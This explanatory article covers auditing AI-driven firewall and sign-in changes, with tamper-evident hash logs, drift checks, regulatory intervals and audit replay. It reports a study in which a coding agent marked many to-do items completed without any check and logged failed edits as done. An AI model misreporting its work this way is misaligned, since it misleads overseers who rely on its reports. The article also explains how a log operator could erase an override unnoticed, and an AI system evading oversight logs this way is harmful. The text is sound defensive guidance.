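Khan and K S (October 2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 sessions in which one developer at Intel, the first author, used a coding agent between April and October. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human instruction to the next. They estimate that 23.4% of the 893 episodes that changed program code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

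The agent also kept a to-do list. It marked 322 items as completed after making edits for them, and 186 of those (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. Anyone who relied on the list would have assumed these items had been verified.

These figures depend on what counts as a check. The study's first set of rules gave a rate of 42.1%. Khan and K S then read samples of 30 episodes and found checks that the rules had missed, such as running the edited script. The fourth version of the rules gave 25.1% before a final correction for errors. The rules also counted failed tests as checks, so the share of episodes without a *successful* check may be higher. But the logs don't show tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent.

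The study covered only programming sessions from one person using one product, so it gives no rate for firewall or sign-in changes. It is still a reason for a company to measure its own rate and to treat "completed" as an unverified claim until the record contains a check.

Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested in the study, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded, but a log written when each edit was requested would show all 40 as done. The study also traced cases in which one session read a file that another had written. The median gap was 8.8 days, and a rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24 connected pairs. If one agent compiles a list of addresses and another uses it in a firewall rule nine days later, an auditor can't connect the two events by their times. The record should include a hash of every input file so that the auditor can trace the list to its source.

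### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A person with full access to an ordinary log can delete the record of an embarrassing override. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent the deletion, but it lets an auditor detect it.

First, a program calculates the hash of each entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With four entries, whose hashes are *H*₁ to *H*₄, the steps are:

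*H*₁₂ = hash(*H*₁, *H*₂)

*H*₃₄ = hash(*H*₃, *H*₄)

root = hash(*H*₁₂, *H*₃₄).

Finally, the program sends the root, the number of entries and the time to a party the operator does not control, such as the outside audit firm. That party keeps every root it receives.

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry, *H*₄ and *H*₁₂. The auditor calculates *H*₃ from the entry, combines it with *H*₄ to get *H*₃₄, and combines that with *H*₁₂ to get a root. If this matches the root that the outside party holds, the entry is unaltered.

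Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, a common method that produces 32-byte hashes. A similar short proof shows that the operator has only added entries between an old root and a new one. The outside party should demand this proof with each new root.

Khan and K S use a simpler design, a chain in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Their program checked 42,398 entries in about a third of a second, so a million would take roughly eight seconds. At that speed, the main reason to prefer a tree is confidentiality. To check a chain, an auditor needs all the entries, which for security settings would show how the company's defences are configured. With a tree, the auditor can verify one entry and see only hashes of the others.

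When the researchers altered one entry in the middle of their chain, the program detected it. But somebody who controls a whole chain can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the chain looks intact. Somebody who controls a tree can do the same, and only a copy of the root held by someone else exposes the alteration. Entries are unprotected until the program sends out the next root. If it sends one every hour, somebody could approve an improper override at 14:05 and erase it at 14:50, so the program should also send a root immediately after any override or any change that loosens a setting.

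Passwords and personal data should be kept out of a tamper-evident log from the start, because deleting a record later would break the hashes. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of the original records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. The agent had often repeated them in its own messages. Their program therefore writes only approved fields to the log. A company should do the same, and keep personal data such as membership lists in a separate store, with only a hash in the log, so that it can delete a list when the law requires. For short items such as phone numbers, the program should add a secret random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

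### Comparing the log with the live settings

Hashing preserves a record as written, including any mistakes or lies. If a validator read an outdated membership list and recorded 40 accounts instead of 1,900, the log will preserve the wrong number. The invented audit in *Nidus* would also have produced a valid hash.

The log also can't contain a change that bypassed the gate. An administrator may change the firewall settings directly during an outage, or an intruder may do so at any time. The only way to find such a change is to compare the live settings with the log.

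A separate program can do this every few minutes, using its own read-only credentials. It reads the live settings, puts them into a standard form and compares them with the last accepted state. There are several kinds of configuration drift:

| What the program finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A live rule with no entry in the log | Somebody made a change outside the gate |
| An accepted change that is not live | The change failed, or somebody reversed it |
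| A temporary rule still live after its expiry | The automatic removal failed |
| Identical rules, but different group members or a new fraud model | Something that the setting depends on has changed |

A comparison can miss a change that somebody makes and reverses between two readings. Many firewalls and identity systems keep their own list of configuration changes, and the program can count the entries. If the firewall lists 214 changes in a month and the gate's log has 211, somebody has to explain the other three, even if the live rules now match. An intruder with full control of the firewall could falsify its list too, so it is still worth testing from outside, for example by trying to reach the database from the internet.

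Like any other automated system that reverses changes, the drift program should send each difference to the gate as a new request. The validator can then remove an unapproved opening within seconds and leave an unapproved block in place until a person looks at it.

### What the rules require

Several rules already cover these settings, and most don't distinguish AI-driven changes from others.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires them to review the configurations of firewalls and similar controls at least once every six months. Changes must also go through a formal approval process. An organisation may check its firewall rules every minute, but it must still carry out the six-monthly review.

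The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. One control requires continuous monitoring, and others require organisations to approve and record configuration changes and to monitor settings. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to monitor, and says "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk. A weekly comparison of settings could therefore qualify as continuous monitoring for a low-stakes system.

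FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, is more specific. Its newer route to certification, FedRAMP 20x, relies on automated checks that the provider repeats throughout the year. An earlier version of the rules, *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required automated checks at least every seven days, or every three for services at a higher level, and other checks every three months. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules, launched in June 2026, set the interval by certification class. According to Schellman, a firm that does these assessments, a Class D provider might have to recheck some items every few hours. A provider applying for certification must also show its status as checked within the previous seven days.

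FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires a yearly assessment of every provider in Classes B, C and D, and it applies to existing 20x certifications from January 2027. The provider must show assessors that its firewall rules are in place and, separately, that they are blocking traffic. Assessors must examine the actual controls and may not rely on documents or screenshots. Providers on the older Rev5 route can spread the assessment of some controls over three years. One of these is the response to unauthorised configuration changes, which only Class D providers must have assessed every year.

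In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their computer systems, including security parameters. A supplementary 2024 regulation requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it. So if a bank lets an AI system both request and apply firewall changes, neither that system nor the team that runs it can approve them. DORA also includes a general requirement to monitor systems continuously, but the supplementary regulation still requires firms to review firewall rules at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

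The most ambitious text, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) from the European standards organisation ETSI, is also voluntary. It describes an automated cycle in which programs collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and update the AI system's compliance status. A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event, such as a new model version or a shift in the data. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* reported in January that certification bodies could use this evidence to issue certificates based on current data. ETSI presents the method as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, but says the Act does not require it. The method assesses AI systems, not the firewall or sign-in rules that they change, so an organisation would have to add those settings to what it measures.

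| Text | Continuous checks | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Permitted for firewall rules | Every six months |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Required where the control applies, at a frequency the organisation sets | At a frequency the organisation sets |
| FedRAMP 20x | Required, at an interval that depends on the class | Every year for Classes B to D |
| DORA | Monitoring required, with no interval for comparing settings | Firewall rules every six months for critical or important functions |
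| ETSI specification | Recommended method, voluntary | Scheduled cycles permitted |

An organisation can thus use the same drift checks and change records to satisfy several of these rules, but continuous checking does not exempt it from periodic reviews under any of the four binding or contractual texts.

### What the periodic audit becomes

When a validator has examined every change, an auditor's time is better spent examining the validator than rereading the firewall rules line by line. The earlier FedRAMP rules already instructed assessors to evaluate the processes a provider uses to check itself.

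Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and has an audit every six months. The auditor first confirms that the validator in use is the approved version, and submits seeded faults to see whether it catches them. The auditor then reviews the rules, listing every amendment since the last audit, who approved it and whether it went through the gate. The auditor also asks the owners of each service whether the rules still describe what they need.

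The auditor should examine every override, which is feasible because 12 a month would come to only 72 in six months, and check whether the same people keep overriding the same rule. The auditor also looks at how much drift the company found, how long it lasted and what explained it.

For the remaining decisions, the auditor draws a random sample of 300 from the 6,000 in the log and replays them in two ways:

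- The auditor runs the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the validator. The result should match the logged decision. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or somebody has altered the validator. A language model may answer differently the second time, so its original output has to be in the record.
- A different tool or a person then judges the same change afresh. The first replay would reproduce a wrong decision just as faithfully as a right one, and only the second can reveal it.

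If the second replay finds no wrong decisions among the 300, the true share is probably below 1%, but there could still be up to about 60 in the full 6,000. The auditor should therefore add every change that exposed the most sensitive systems to the sample. The draw should take place after the outside party has received the root. The operator then can't alter the chosen records unnoticed, because it has to produce each one with at most 20 hashes that link it to the root the outside party already holds.

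### Why continuous checks don't replace the audit

An automated check can keep passing after its rule is out of date. Suppose an invariant forbids internet access to the database at 10.2.0.5, and the company moves the database to 10.2.8.5. The check still passes every day, and the log fills with correctly signed evidence about an address the database no longer uses. Repeated passes don't make the evidence stronger, because they all depend on the same outdated address. An auditor who asks the database team where the database is would find the problem in minutes.

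*Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes two ways a gate can decay. It may start to reject legitimate work, which is soon noticed because people complain. Or, as with the moved database, the system around it may change until the check no longer restricts anything, and nobody complains. The paper predicts that the second kind will be more common. It proposes testing this by replaying a fixed set of faults against the same gate as the surrounding system changes, but reports no results.

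A setting can also become wrong without being changed. After a supplier's contract ends, the rule that lets the supplier into the network still matches its approved specification, so neither the gate nor the drift program raises an alarm. Under PCI DSS, reviewers must confirm that configurations are "relevant and effective". A program can test whether a rule is effective, but someone who knows about the contract has to judge whether it is still relevant. A company could automate part of this by giving each permission an end date, though a person would still have to choose the date.

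Research offers little guidance on how validators perform as they age. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern. Only 14 focused on whether a system remains valid over time, compared with 105 on its behaviour. The count covers papers that appeared up to March 2026 and doesn't measure their quality.

Without better evidence on how quickly a validator decays, a company can treat the legally required audit intervals as a minimum and add an audit after each major change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) take this approach, with independent assessments at least once a year and in response to significant changes or new risks. A new model behind the AI system, a new version of the validator or a large rewrite of the invariants would all count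 as major changes. If a company replaces its model in February and the next audit is due in June, the auditor should replay a sample of the new model's changes in March rather than wait until June.
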